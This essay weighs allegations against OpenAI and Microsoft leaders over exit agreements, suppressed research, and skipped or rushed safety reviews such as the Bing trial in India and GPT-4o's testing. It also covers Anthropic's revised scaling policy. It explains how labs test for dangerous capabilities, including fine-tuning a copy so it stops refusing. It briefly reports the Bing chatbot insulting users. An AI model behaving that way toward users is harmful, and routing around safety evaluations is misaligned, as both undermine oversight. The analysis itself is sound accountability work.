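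Altman's denial can be read narrowly, as saying only that he didn't know about the clause in the exit papers. His signature on the incorporation papers doesn't contradict that. But most employees would have understood him to mean that he hadn't known OpenAI claimed any such power over their equity. If he did know, his statement misled them by omission, much as a sincere opinion can mislead under *Omnicare* when the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it.

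In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the clause, and wrote that the affair had destroyed his belief in Altman's integrity (The Decoder). The declaration accompanied a request by twelve former OpenAI staff to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). Markov said Altman had denied any knowledge of the clause at an all-hands meeting just before Vox published the signatures (Futurism). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) independently reports that Altman and other executives attended a staff meeting about the contract that same Wednesday.

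Markov can therefore testify to what Altman said, but his conclusion that Altman knew it was false seems to rest on the same signatures that everyone else could see. By then he also worked for a competitor and was supporting a lawsuit against OpenAI. That is a reason not to treat his conclusion as additional evidence, but it doesn't justify dismissing his memory of the meeting.

The documents prove what the terms were, and Altman and Kwon both acknowledged the provision on equity. At least some senior leaders very probably knew about it, since three executives had signed the papers that departing employees received. Whether Altman himself knew remains disputed. The best place to look for an answer would be OpenAI's emails with its lawyers from 2019, when the provision first appeared, or from 2023, when he signed the incorporation papers.

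### Releasing former staff

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI sent former employees a memo saying that it had not canceled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It apologized for "only changing this language now", as NBC Los Angeles reported. The company also removed the wording from its standard exit contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) found that the release covered most past employees. In its statement to CNBC, OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such a clause and are also likely to know the most.

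OpenAI also still controlled the tender offers, so a former employee who held unsold units in the summer of 2024 had a reason to stay on good terms with the company, despite the promises in the memo.

The secrecy clause made it hard to tell who was free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published soon after the memo, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release and that anyone still bound by the clause could not say so. It proposed that former staff who were free should announce it. The idea comes from internet companies that regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government orders. If a company receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that an order has arrived.

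Exit agreements that penalize speaking out make silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose that a former employee who knows of a serious problem would speak publicly 40% of the time if free to do so, but only 2% of the time if a contract put millions of dollars at stake. If ten such people decided independently, the chance that all ten would keep quiet is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, if they were free to speak, and 0.98^10, or about 82%, if they were under contract. Silence from the free group would be strong evidence that there was no widely known problem, while silence from the group under contract would be almost no evidence.

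The percentages are invented, and people don't actually decide independently. But Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. How little the earlier leavers had said was a poor reason for reassurance, because they had kept quiet partly to avoid losing their OpenAI equity.

Vague farewells are just as hard to interpret. An employee who has signed the agreement may write only that it is time for a new chapter, whether they know of misconduct or are simply tired. The contract makes vagueness more likely in both cases, so a vague farewell doesn't show that its writer is hiding something. Leike criticized OpenAI by name in his posts on the day Piper's first article appeared, so the threat evidently didn't silence him. But an outsider can't tell whether he named no product or process because he was wary of it.

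The exit agreements are evidence about the candor of OpenAI's leaders, but they are little direct evidence about the safety of its models. A company could write oppressive contracts and still test its models carefully, and the people who draft exit papers are not the ones who run the tests. But OpenAI let people earn equity without explaining what they would have to sign to keep it, and it kept the public from learning that its potential critics were bound. Outsiders should therefore ask for more documentation when the same leaders vouch for something that only insiders can see, such as the results of an unpublished safety test.

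### Tom Cunningham's farewell message

Tom Cunningham was an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter before he joined OpenAI's economic research team, where he co-authored a study of how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. He left OpenAI in September 2025 and went to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Wired reported on his departure that December.

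eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarizes what Wired found. Cunningham had become frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as what he called OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired learned of the message from its sources.

Cunningham's wording became harsher as other outlets retold the story. In Gizmodo's version, he wrote that the team was more or less functioning as an advocacy arm, leaving out any tension between two roles. Futurism's *Closed Book* changed "advocacy" to "propaganda", which suggests dishonesty, whereas an advocate can select true facts that suit a client. Readers who saw only the last version would think Cunningham had made a more serious accusation than the one eWeek quotes.

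Even on the mildest reading, his message is a serious criticism from someone who knew the team's work and had experience of research inside large companies. It is also a judgement about culture, and in the passages these outlets reported, he identifies no suppressed paper, altered figure or executive who blocked a result.

Four people spoke to Wired, according to Futurism, and at least one more member of the team had left in recent months. Some of those who spoke anonymously said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on the economic downsides of AI, such as lost jobs, and preferred good news. As an example of good news, eWeek cites a report claiming that OpenAI's products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI's files could show whether the company became more cautious, but nobody has published them, and these sources, like Fortune's on the compute, may not be independent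 of one another.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team's analysis covered disruptions as well as benefits. That may be true, but a team could expand its research and still leave out results its employer disliked.

Kwon also responded, in an internal Slack message after Cunningham left. He wrote that his view on hard subjects "is not that we shouldn't talk about them". He argued that OpenAI was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, and that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. According to Futurism, he wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research on such subjects.

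A company has a respectable strategic reason not to announce that its product may eliminate a million jobs when it has no solution to propose, because the announcement could cause alarm without helping anyone. An economist could answer that governments need the estimate to work out their own solutions, and that waiting for OpenAI to find one first wastes time. If the two sides disagreed only about this, their disagreement would be strategic.

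### What Miles Brundage did and didn't allege

Wired connected Cunningham's complaint with the departure of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, in October 2024. The economic research team had been part of Brundage's group until shortly before he left, when OpenAI moved it under Chatterji. According to Gizmodo, the team's later reporting line ran up to Chris Lehane, who handles OpenAI's dealings with governments and the public. That arrangement could easily expose researchers to pressure to serve the company's lobbying, although the reporting line alone doesn't show that anyone applied it.

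In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. That is the part of his post that eWeek quotes. In the next sentence, he called some publishing constraints reasonable for companies and noted that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. He had not always agreed with how the company reviewed publications. "For me the constraints have become too much," he concluded.

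He did not allege that OpenAI had suppressed a finding, changed a conclusion or stopped a paper because it was embarrassing. A slow review process applied equally to every paper could also have led him to leave. He listed other reasons for leaving, including wanting to be less biased and feeling that he had done much of what he set out to do, and wrote that he couldn't say which mattered most. He still hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI on levels of AI capability, and he recommended the company to most people considering a job there.

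Brundage wrote in the same post, while he was still an employee, that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. He could evidently say some unwelcome things in public, even if he couldn't publish as much research as he wanted. But he was about to leave on friendly terms and had reasons to be tactful, so his silence about suppressed findings doesn't prove that there were none.

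Fortune (2024) described an earlier clash between Altman and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, over a paper. The clash suggests Altman could be sensitive to critical research, but a dispute with a director is poor evidence of how OpenAI reviewed its employees' drafts.

### When selective publication misleads

OpenAI isn't obliged to publish every study its employees begin. Researchers abandon projects that aren't working, reviewers reject weak papers, and detailed figures on who uses ChatGPT could help a competitor or compromise users' privacy. Withholding work for these reasons is an ordinary editorial choice, and it doesn't mislead anyone who knows that a company publishes only some of its work.

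Selective publication is misleading when a company chooses studies by their results and presents them as a fair picture. Suppose a lab's economists finish 20 equally good studies, ten with good news about AI and ten with bad news. If reviewers approve nine of the good-news studies and one of the bad-news studies, 90% of the studies the public sees will be favorable, although the true share is 50%. Every published number may still be correct. A reader who knew the approval rates could recover the true split by dividing the number of published studies of each kind by its rate (9/0.9 = 10 and 1/0.1 = 10), but only the lab knows those rates.

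OpenAI has published at least one unflattering result. A report it released in August 2026 showed no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee (Fortune 2026). Two of the report's five authors were academics whom OpenAI had paid, and the other three were employees. OpenAI therefore doesn't publish only good news, but it could still be filtering its research as in the example, where one bad-news study also got through. Fortune also thought that OpenAI had buried the result. The report appeared almost a year after Cunningham left, when the company had already faced months of criticism for publishing selectively.

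More specific allegations about research that OpenAI didn't publish came out in the spring of 2026. Jasmine Sun reported in The New York Times that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five research projects, according to people who asked not to be named. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, lists their subjects:

- AI's effects on the environment;
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT;
- the gap between cities and the countryside;
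- how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions;
- long-run economic forecasts.

This list is far easier to check than Cunningham's message, since someone at OpenAI must know whether each project existed and why it ended. Lehane spoke on the record and did not deny that the company was giving some kinds of research lower priority. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he told Sun. Sun's anonymous sources described a blunter rule, that OpenAI would not "release something about a problem until we have a solution for it".

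Saunders thinks that both versions amount to the same posture, but they would have quite different effects. If OpenAI prefers applied work, it chooses studies by topic. That can leave the public ignorant of a whole subject, and it may be a bad policy for a company with such valuable data, but it needn't distort the results within the subjects that OpenAI does study. Under the rule the anonymous sources describe, publication would depend on what a study found. OpenAI could immediately publish a study finding that ChatGPT gave students good career advice, but would have to hold back one finding the opposite until it had a remedy. Applied consistently, that rule would produce a misleading record even if every executive who followed it meant well. Kwon's wish to build solutions gives the sources some support, though his message doesn't make publication depend on a solution.

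Saunders also goes beyond the evidence in places. He treats the five projects as findings that OpenAI is withholding, but he acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows what the results would have been, and he describes one project as a study that OpenAI started and then dropped. Ending a project before it has results is very different from withholding a finished paper. He also concedes that reasonable researchers could have objected to long-run forecasts about such a young technology.

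His comparison with Anthropic is useful but has a similar limit. Anthropic has published research in which users regretted letting its Claude model make personal decisions, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude to write code finished not much faster and understood their work less well. Saunders sees this as a real difference from OpenAI, but observes that Anthropic has built part of its brand on publishing bad news. eWeek noted that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favorable regulation. If he were right, Anthropic might also be holding back reassuring results. Nobody in these accounts has produced evidence that it is, but publishing bad news doesn't show that a lab chooses fairly which results to publish.

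Saunders compares OpenAI's choices with those of drug companies, which for decades left failed clinical trials unpublished until reforms forced more disclosure. The comparison suggests that labs could announce their studies before they know the results, so that outsiders could at least see which ones were never published.

For the studies already in dispute, the decisive records are in OpenAI's files. Dated drafts would show whether a project had results when someone stopped it. Review comments would show the reasons, such as whether a reviewer wanted a larger sample or worried about the headlines. But a reviewer can also give sound statistical advice selectively, demanding large samples only from papers with bad news. To detect that, an investigator would need the rejected papers as well as the published ones, and would have to compare how OpenAI treated papers of similar quality with good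 and bad news.

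## Safety reviews said to have been skipped or shortened at OpenAI

Former OpenAI researchers, executives and directors have accused the company of skipping or rushing safety checks on several versions of GPT-4, the large language model it released in March 2023. One of them has also questioned whether OpenAI ran a type of test that its own rules required. A claim that a lab skipped a safety review should be easier to settle than a claim about its unpublished research, because reviews and releases have dates.

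Some of these accusations are that OpenAI skipped a review, and others are that it completed one quickly. Speed alone doesn't show that a lab cut corners, because a lab that does in one week what used to take four may have hired more testers.

### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

OpenAI trains models, and Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in it, builds them into products such as the Bing search engine. Because either company could release a dangerous model to the public, they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new ones. Microsoft described the process in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need a review. Staff then documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. The review had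 to come before the model's "first release or downstream deployment", where downstream deployment includes use inside another product. Microsoft separately reviewed the safety of the finished product afterwards.

Microsoft wrote that the companies had established this process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4. Its description omits the thresholds and what would happen if the companies disagreed, but it is clear about the order of events, which is the part relevant to what happened in India.

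### The Bing test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, publicly criticised the company in a June 2024 New York Times article by Roose (2024). Most of his criticisms were judgements, such as that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI and that its safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. But he also gave one example that could be checked. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

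Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting, not on Bing, and was repeating what colleagues had told him. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied his account, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. At that point, readers had little reason to believe a secondhand story over a denial from the company that ran the test. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed, since Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article was one Microsoft denied.

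After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran a "small flight", a trial on a limited number of users, which included results from an early version of what became GPT-4.

| What Kokotajlo alleged | Microsoft's first answer | Microsoft's second answer |
|---|---|---|
| The test in India used an early GPT-4 | It used no OpenAI model | It did use one, in a small trial |
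| The safety board had not approved the test | A predecessor of the board approved the first GPT-4 release, in early 2023 | The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later |
| The board found out and did nothing to stop a wider release | A general denial | No direct answer, although approving the test later is not quite doing nothing |

Microsoft therefore confirmed the two most important facts but not Kokotajlo's description of how the board reacted. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still includes Microsoft's denial but not its reversal.

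There were public signs of the test long before Kokotajlo spoke. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had complained about the chatbot's behavior in November 2022, months before its strange conversations with American journalists made the news. Semafor found a post on a Microsoft forum in which a user in India said the bot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service representative on the forum didn't seem to know what the users were talking about. Microsoft said at the time that its tests in India had used "earlier models", which could easily include an early GPT-4, though few readers would have understood it that way. The posts showed that members of the public had used a badly behaved chatbot, but outsiders needed someone inside one of the companies to confirm which model it ran on.

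This looks like corner-cutting. Microsoft could argue that a small trial isn't a release, but the companies' rule covered use of the model inside another product, and the people in India were using one. The board's later approval suggests that it found the risk acceptable, but a review held after the test can't protect the people who took part. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" leaves some doubt about which body existed in 2022 and what its rules were, though Microsoft's own paper dates the joint process to 2021. In that paper, Microsoft describes many rounds of testing before a limited preview of Bing Chat and does not mention the trial in India.

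The lapse was primarily Microsoft's, because Microsoft ran the test. OpenAI's responsibility depends on what its own people knew and did about it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, later said that the missing review "was kind of completely ignored". Rosie Campbell testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board evaluated it, NeuronFeed reported. Microsoft had already conceded this, so her testimony added little to the evidence that it happened.

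### What OpenAI's directors heard

The test also raised the question of whether Altman had been candid with OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to oversee the company's safety work. Tasha McCauley, a board member, reportedly learned of the test only when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the episode was one of the red flags that led the directors to fire him in November 2023.

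Altman's silence wasn't necessarily deception. He may not have known about the test yet, or he may have thought a small trial by another company was too minor to mention. The second explanation would still show poor judgement about what a safety board is for.

Another episode from that period is harder to explain as an oversight. In December 2022 Altman reportedly assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, which let customers adapt the model to particular tasks and deployed it as a personal assistant. Altman's reported assurance was specific, the directors were entitled to an accurate answer, and the record contradicts what he told them. But there is no evidence of what Altman believed when he spoke, and a chief executive can misremember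 which features a panel has cleared.

Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had often given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board that replaced hers, responded that an independent review had found the decision to fire Altman was not based on "concerns regarding product safety or security", according to Silicon UK. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

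Taylor's reply is compatible with Toner's complaint that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety reviews, because directors can fire a chief executive for that without believing that any product is dangerous. The employees' support for Altman is also irrelevant, because most of them had not been at the board meetings.

### Murati's testimony about a safety clearance

In a video deposition played in court on May 6, 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

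Murati had checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. The memos Ilya Sutskever sent to fellow directors in the fall of 2023 appear to describe the same episode, and they identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. They also include Kwon's reply to Murati on Slack, the company's messaging service: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression".

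Kwon wrote his message at the time, before there was a lawsuit, and he was the lawyer whose advice Altman had cited, so the message makes it very likely that Altman's statement was wrong. It is weaker evidence of whether Altman knew that. Kwon wrote of an "impression", which suggests he thought Altman might have misunderstood something. A busy executive could have taken a lawyer's casual remark as clearance, or heard from someone else in the legal department that clearance had been given. Altman could also have invented it to save time. By answering "no", Murati told the court which of these she believed, but she could not observe what Altman was thinking.

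Murati had other reasons for her view. Asked whether she had found Altman candid with her by the fall of 2023, she said "Not always." Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her concern about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". If he often did this, an innocent misunderstanding about the lawyers becomes less likely. But the pattern rests partly on her own judgement of other conversations, so it isn't fully separate evidence to an outsider. Sutskever's memos don't independently confirm her account of the conversation either, because she had given him material for them.

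Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and could gain from damage to OpenAI's reputation. But she testified under penalty of perjury about an exchange that left a written trace, so lying would have been risky and easy to expose.

An OpenAI representative said the matter was "not a big deal", which may be a fair description of the consequences but is not a denial. Altman has attributed the broader complaints about his honesty to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. Avoiding conflict might well explain why he would tell a colleague that the lawyers had settled an awkward question, but it would not make the statement true.

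### What the testimony leaves open about the model

Murati's accusation is about deception, so it doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. According to TokenFeed, she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If so, nobody skipped the review, and the episode was at most an attempt to cut corners, which failed because she contacted the right person instead of taking Altman's word for it.

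The board's review doesn't clear Altman either. Even if the board members found nothing wrong with GPT-4 Turbo, Murati was right to check what he had told her about the lawyers. In the reported testimony, she gives no test result and doesn't say the model was unsafe.

The episode mainly shows how much the process depended on individuals. If a chief executive could waive a review by reporting a conversation with a lawyer, the board worked only as long as someone questioned him. Requiring the lawyers to put any exemption in writing would have prevented the dispute.

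### What the jury decided

Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty a major theme of the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they cross-examined him about it using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner. In closing arguments, they reminded the jury that OpenAI's directors had once stopped trusting him.

The jury nevertheless sided with OpenAI, but its verdict concerned the company's charitable mission and did not settle whether Altman told Murati the truth. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, argued in closing that no evidence showed that Musk had placed restrictions on his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. A juror could accept that argument and also believe all of Murati's deposition. A verdict for Musk would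 not have resolved the questions about the safety board either.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it already had a written standard for safety evaluations, the first version of its Preparedness Framework, adopted on December 18, 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). In it, OpenAI promised to evaluate all its frontier models for severe risks, including "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. A model first evaluated at 1 unit and finished at 16 would need evaluations at 2, 4, 8 and 16. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was rated "medium" or lower.

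People familiar with the launch said safety staff felt pressured to rush these tests to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had already set, according to a newspaper investigation republished by the Sun Journal. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they took place within a single week. The representative said a week was enough to complete them, but that the schedule was squeezed and the company was rethinking its approach.

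OpenAI denied that it had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The representative said top executives fully supported the team and had agreed in April that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. That plan would have let the company keep its launch date without ignoring a bad result. A team that knows it has no such fallback has a much stronger incentive to find the model safe.

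OpenAI's launch announcement described testing that lasted more than a week. The company said it had run evaluations throughout training, on versions with and without safeguards, and that GPT-4o rated no higher than medium risk for cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, or acting autonomously. It also said that more than 70 outside experts had tried to find problems with the model. If this account is accurate, the week in question covered the last stage of testing.

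The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. If a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts, testers who made 3,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3000), whether they took a week or a month. With 300 attempts, the chance would fall to about 26%. Automated tests can run thousands of attempts overnight.

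Other parts of a safety evaluation are harder to speed up. When a result is ambiguous, someone has to read the transcripts, work out what went wrong and perhaps design a better test. A model that fails a task at first might pass it days later, once the testers learn how to prompt it. A week leaves little time for this work, so the staff who complained may have been right that the tests were worse than they should have been, even if every planned test was completed.

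None of the requirements quoted above sets a minimum number of days for testing. On the available evidence, OpenAI shortened the testing of GPT-4o but did not skip it, and whether a week was enough is mostly a strategic disagreement about how long to delay a launch for more assurance. It would be corner-cutting if the team had left out a required evaluation or recorded one as complete when it wasn't. Outsiders could not check this at the launch. OpenAI had committed in the framework to publishing a scorecard of its results, but critics complained that nearly six months after adopting the framework, the company had offered only a short summary for GPT-4o.

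### Adler's question about fine-tuned models

Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years. He had previously led its testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler*. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that when he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race to build AGI "a very risky gamble". He disagreed with the whole industry's strategy, arguing that even a lab that wanted to act responsibly would face rivals who could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster.

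His later, much more specific criticism concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. A chatbot that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still know a lot about them. Testers can fine-tune a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, then measure what it can do. Tests of the ordinary chatbot might miss these abilities, but a criminal who stole the model could bring them out by fine-tuning it too.

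In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed to testing "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a way of using the model to cause harm, such as by making a weapon, and mitigations are safeguards. The commitment is unusually specific about what OpenAI would test and in what condition, so readers can compare it with the company's published reports on its models.

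Adler made that comparison in 2025 and concluded that it was "not clear" from the public reports that OpenAI was following through. OpenAI might have run the tests and left them out of its reports, perhaps to avoid giving ideas to people who would misuse them, so retellings that say he proved OpenAI skipped the tests go too far.

The strength of the evidence from an omission depends on how consistently OpenAI reports the tests it runs. If it would mention such tests in 90% of its reports when it had run them, a report without them would be ten times more likely if OpenAI had not run them (100% against 10%). If it would mention them only half the time, the omission would be only twice as likely. Adler used to lead this kind of testing, so he knows what a thorough report would normally contain. But he based his argument on public documents, so readers don't have to trust his memory of what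 happened inside the company.

OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-4o that it had used "custom fine-tuning and prompts" to bring out the model's capabilities. This shows that OpenAI did some fine-tuning for its tests, but not whether it made a separate version of the model for each type of misuse, as the framework required. A single version trained to follow instructions without refusing would fit this description but not meet the commitment.

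OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Adler objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025). He also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. Openly dropping a test can be a strategic choice, but Adler's complaint was partly that OpenAI had not drawn attention to the change. Dropping the requirement also doesn't excuse OpenAI's failure to run any tests that were required during the 16 months it applied.

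The company did run tests of this kind later in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model past the framework's danger thresholds, and made 17 recommendations. The review was deliberately narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published statement. Still, it gave readers an outside group's description of the experiments, which they did not have for the earlier models. The tests were especially important for this model because OpenAI could not prevent strangers from fine-tuning it. They do not show what the company did for models it kept on its own servers.

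Adler thought OpenAI was the only major lab to have made this commitment, and he called its vision "truly laudable". Anthropic had not made the same promise, so it could not have broken it, but that doesn't mean it tested its models more thoroughly. Adler proposed that every leading company test fine-tuned versions, or at least take some intermediate steps towards doing so.

### How strong the evidence is in each case

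The claim that the trial in India lacked prior approval is the best established of these allegations. Microsoft publicly denied the lapse before admitting it, and it had no reason to damage its credibility by admitting to something that hadn't happened. The admission also shows that the denial was unreliable. Shaw said that the company found the trial only "after more research", which suggests that he first answered before anyone had looked carefully. A company's denial should carry more weight when it explains what its staff checked.

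Murati's testimony is strong evidence of what Altman said to her, and Kwon's message makes it stronger. Being under oath gave her more reason to tell the truth, but no better knowledge of what Altman believed. The evidence that his statement was false is therefore much stronger than the evidence that he lied, although the claim that he lied is still more than speculation. Notes of any conversation between Altman and OpenAI's lawyers about GPT-4 Turbo would help show whether he lied or was mistaken.

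OpenAI's own representative agreed that the schedule for GPT-4o was tight, which supports anonymous complaints that would normally be the weakest evidence here. The quality of the tests is still in dispute. The test logs could settle that question, unlike unnamed employees' statements that they felt rushed.

By contrast, anyone can repeat Adler's comparison, and it doesn't depend on a source's motives, but it can only show that OpenAI's reports don't demonstrate compliance. OpenAI could settle whether it complied by publishing a list of the models it fine-tuned between December 2023 and April 2025 and the type of misuse it tested each one for, without including any of the dangerous results.

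## Mrinank Sharma's letter and Anthropic's revised safety policy

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026 with a letter containing almost nothing that outsiders can check. Fifteen days later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep acceptably low. Sharma did not mention the policy change, so it may not explain his letter.

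### What Sharma wrote

Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. In his letter, which he reproduced in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma lists his work on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users), on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and on one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He was therefore in a good position to know how well Anthropic's safeguards worked.

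The most quoted sentence in Sharma's letter is "The world is in peril." In the next sentence, he attributes the danger to "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just to AI or bioweapons.

| Subject | What Sharma wrote |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | He praises his colleagues' kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions. He also says that they "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". |
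| Society | The world faces many crises at once, and people's wisdom must grow as fast as their power to affect the world. |
| Himself | He has achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. He hopes to write, perhaps study for a poetry degree, and do more coaching and community work. |

Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in the organization and in society at large.

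Sharma names no decision, model release, executive or rule in his letter. Apart from his last day, the only event he dates is a team retreat in August 2024, where he remembers reading a Mary Oliver poem to his colleagues. His comment about pressure is a mild judgement of Anthropic's culture, since a company can face pressure without giving in to it. His remark about values suggests he thought people at Anthropic, including himself, sometimes fell short of their values.

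In a footnote, Sharma says he wrote about these pressures in more detail in two internal documents. One is titled *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the other proposes using internal transparency and accountability to strengthen the company's safety mission. He says he would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent it. When he posted the letter on his own site later that week, he added that he hadn't expected so much attention and had only wanted to say goodbye "honestly, lovingly". He then announced a period of silence and promised readers would hear from him soon.

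### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Sharma left, set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. A model that reached a threshold needed stricter safeguards, which were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline and ASL-3 the next level, but Anthropic had left ASL-4 largely undefined. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or version 3.0, replaced the 2025 version on February 24.

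| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | A set of company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Training | If a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready, pause training of any model at least as capable | Delay development of highly capable models in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
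| Models already in use | Apply interim protections or, if those fail, withdraw the model | Publish regular Risk Reports explaining whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act | If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' risks, the board and an outside trust must approve it |
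| Notice of changes | Publish the new version before it takes effect | Publish it before or on the day it takes effect |

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that the model is safe, or if every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. In that case, the old policy required a pause unless Anthropic invoked its exception for careless rivals, while the new one requires an explanation.

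Anthropic kept some of its earlier commitments. It said it would maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, and it kept a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though this was not a promise to do so, as Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of changes.

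### The case for the revision

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement on the day it took effect. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would produce clear evidence of danger that would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that the risk was high. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that Anthropic expected to need later might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

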